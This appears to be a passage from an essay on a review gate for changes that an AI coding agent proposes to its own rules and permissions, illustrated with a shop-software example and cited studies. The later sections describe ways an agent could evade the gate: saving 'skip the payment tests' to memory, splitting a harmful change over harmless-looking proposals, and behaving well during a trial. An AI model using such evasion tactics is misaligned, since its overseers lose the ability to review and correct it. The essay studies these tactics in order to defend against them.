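The gate first splits the edit into four proposals. Otherwise the whole edit would count as an oversight change, and the harmless correction would have to wait for the slowest decision. A hurried reviewer might also read the first item and approve everything.

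The corrected path is a repair. The log shows that the old folder doesn't exist, and the project's history shows where the tests went. The program checks that the new command finds and runs at least as many tests as the old one did before the move, rather than relying on a success report, which an agent can receive even when no tests have run. The program then changes the line and records the reason. Mehtiyev and colleagues give some support for correcting such a line promptly, since no agent in their experiment used an old path after it was corrected.

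Deleting the two-second wait is a shared change, because it removes a step whose purpose nobody remembers. The lead developer has a model search the project's history, and it finds a two-year-old message saying that the warehouse company had blocked the shop for sending too many requests. If the company has since dropped its limit on requests, the lead developer can approve the deletion and record why. If it hasn't, the lead developer keeps the wait and records the reason for it. If the search had found nothing, the lead developer could have tried the software without the wait on a test copy of the warehouse system, but that would have proved little if the copy didn't have the limit.

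Deleting a rule would probably change what the agent does. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on requests where a rule that maintainers had deleted would have applied. The models followed the rule 27 to 33 percentage points less often when it was missing. The drop was only 12 points when the deleted rule duplicated another line, so a reviewer should check whether the file states the rule elsewhere.

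Skipping the payment tests is also a shared change, because those tests protect customers' money. It would be an oversight change if the gate used the same tests to judge proposals. The 12 timeouts are good evidence that the present arrangement doesn't work, but they aren't evidence about whether payments work. The lead developer rejects the proposal and suggests running the tests every night and before each release, with a longer time limit. The agent resubmits it in that form.

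During the 30-day trial, the team counts the faults that the nightly run finds but the daytime tests missed. Thirty clean nights wouldn't rule out a rare fault, so the team will keep running the tests before each release after the trial.

The new permission is an oversight change, so it goes to the head of engineering, who is responsible for the shop's software and doesn't use the agent. She asks what the agent could do under the new line that it can't do today. It could have deleted the two-second wait and the payment tests by calling them out of date, so she refuses. But the agent has submitted 60 corrected paths, according to the log, and she checks 20 of them and finds no mistakes. So she writes a narrower rule that lets the program also accept renamed commands, in one project, for 90 days. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise reserves such decisions for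 an authority that the proposed update can't alter or replace.

### The objection that the gate is too slow

Agents can propose changes much faster than people can read them. In the experiment by Tayebati and colleagues, agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, or about 144 per run. At ten minutes each, a person would need 24 hours to read the rules from one run. The program rejected 46% of the rules, but reading the rest would still have taken 13 hours per run.

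The gate can't work if a person has to read every proposal, so it must group repeated proposals, accept repairs automatically and limit how many reach the owner. The limit will delay some good changes. In the cost model, each day a good change waits costs $10, while each day a harmful one stays in force costs $400. A team should adjust the limit if its ratio between these costs is different.

Automated checks take time too. The system that Tayebati and colleagues tested took 1.7 to 7 times as long as the agent alone and cost 1.72 times as much. Most of the delay came from waiting for an evaluation after every turn. An agent that proposes a change can usually keep working with a safe, logged workaround while the gate tests the proposal.

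*Layered Mutability* argues that slow review has its own dangers because the agent's memory keeps changing while people deliberate. An outdated instruction also keeps doing damage in the meantime. Proposals should therefore have a review deadline, such as five working days, after which they go to a deputy. They shouldn't take effect just because nobody answered, or an overworked owner would end up approving everything by default. The owner can still suspend a harmful procedure at once.

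### The objection that the gate is too weak

Changes that are good individually can add up to a bad procedure. In one of the runs by Tayebati and colleagues, the agent was 1.7 points ahead of an unmodified copy in the first quarter of the tasks but 1.6 points behind in the last. Over the same period, its active rules grew from 13 to 70, and every one had passed the gate. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A second check on the whole set of rules missed the decline because it replayed only recorded failures and looked for large drops in single cases.

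Comparing a change with a baseline is meant to catch this problem, but the comparison has to include ordinary work as well as past failures. A team also needs to know when to stop adding rules. According to *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), the developers of a digital presenter for the shopping service Taobao Live stop when the remaining errors are rare and scattered and a new rule is more likely to break something than to help.

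An agent might also get around the gate by saving "skip the payment tests" to its memory. The gate therefore has to cover every store that later sessions read, and the surrounding program has to enforce it. Soni's program similarly carries out an action only if a separate component has issued a single-use token for it. An automated check of all 291 possible states of a small model of this mechanism found no way past it. This supports the design, but the real software could still contain a fault that the model leaves out.

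The gate offers much less protection against an agent that deliberately misleads its reviewers. Tayebati and colleagues assume that their agent isn't trying to do so. A deceptive agent could spread a harmful change over several proposals that each look harmless, though reviewers might catch this by comparing the whole procedure with its original version. It could also behave well during the trial, and a longer trial wouldn't reliably reveal the deception. For actions that could do severe and permanent harm, the team should rely on permissions that no change to a written procedure can widen.
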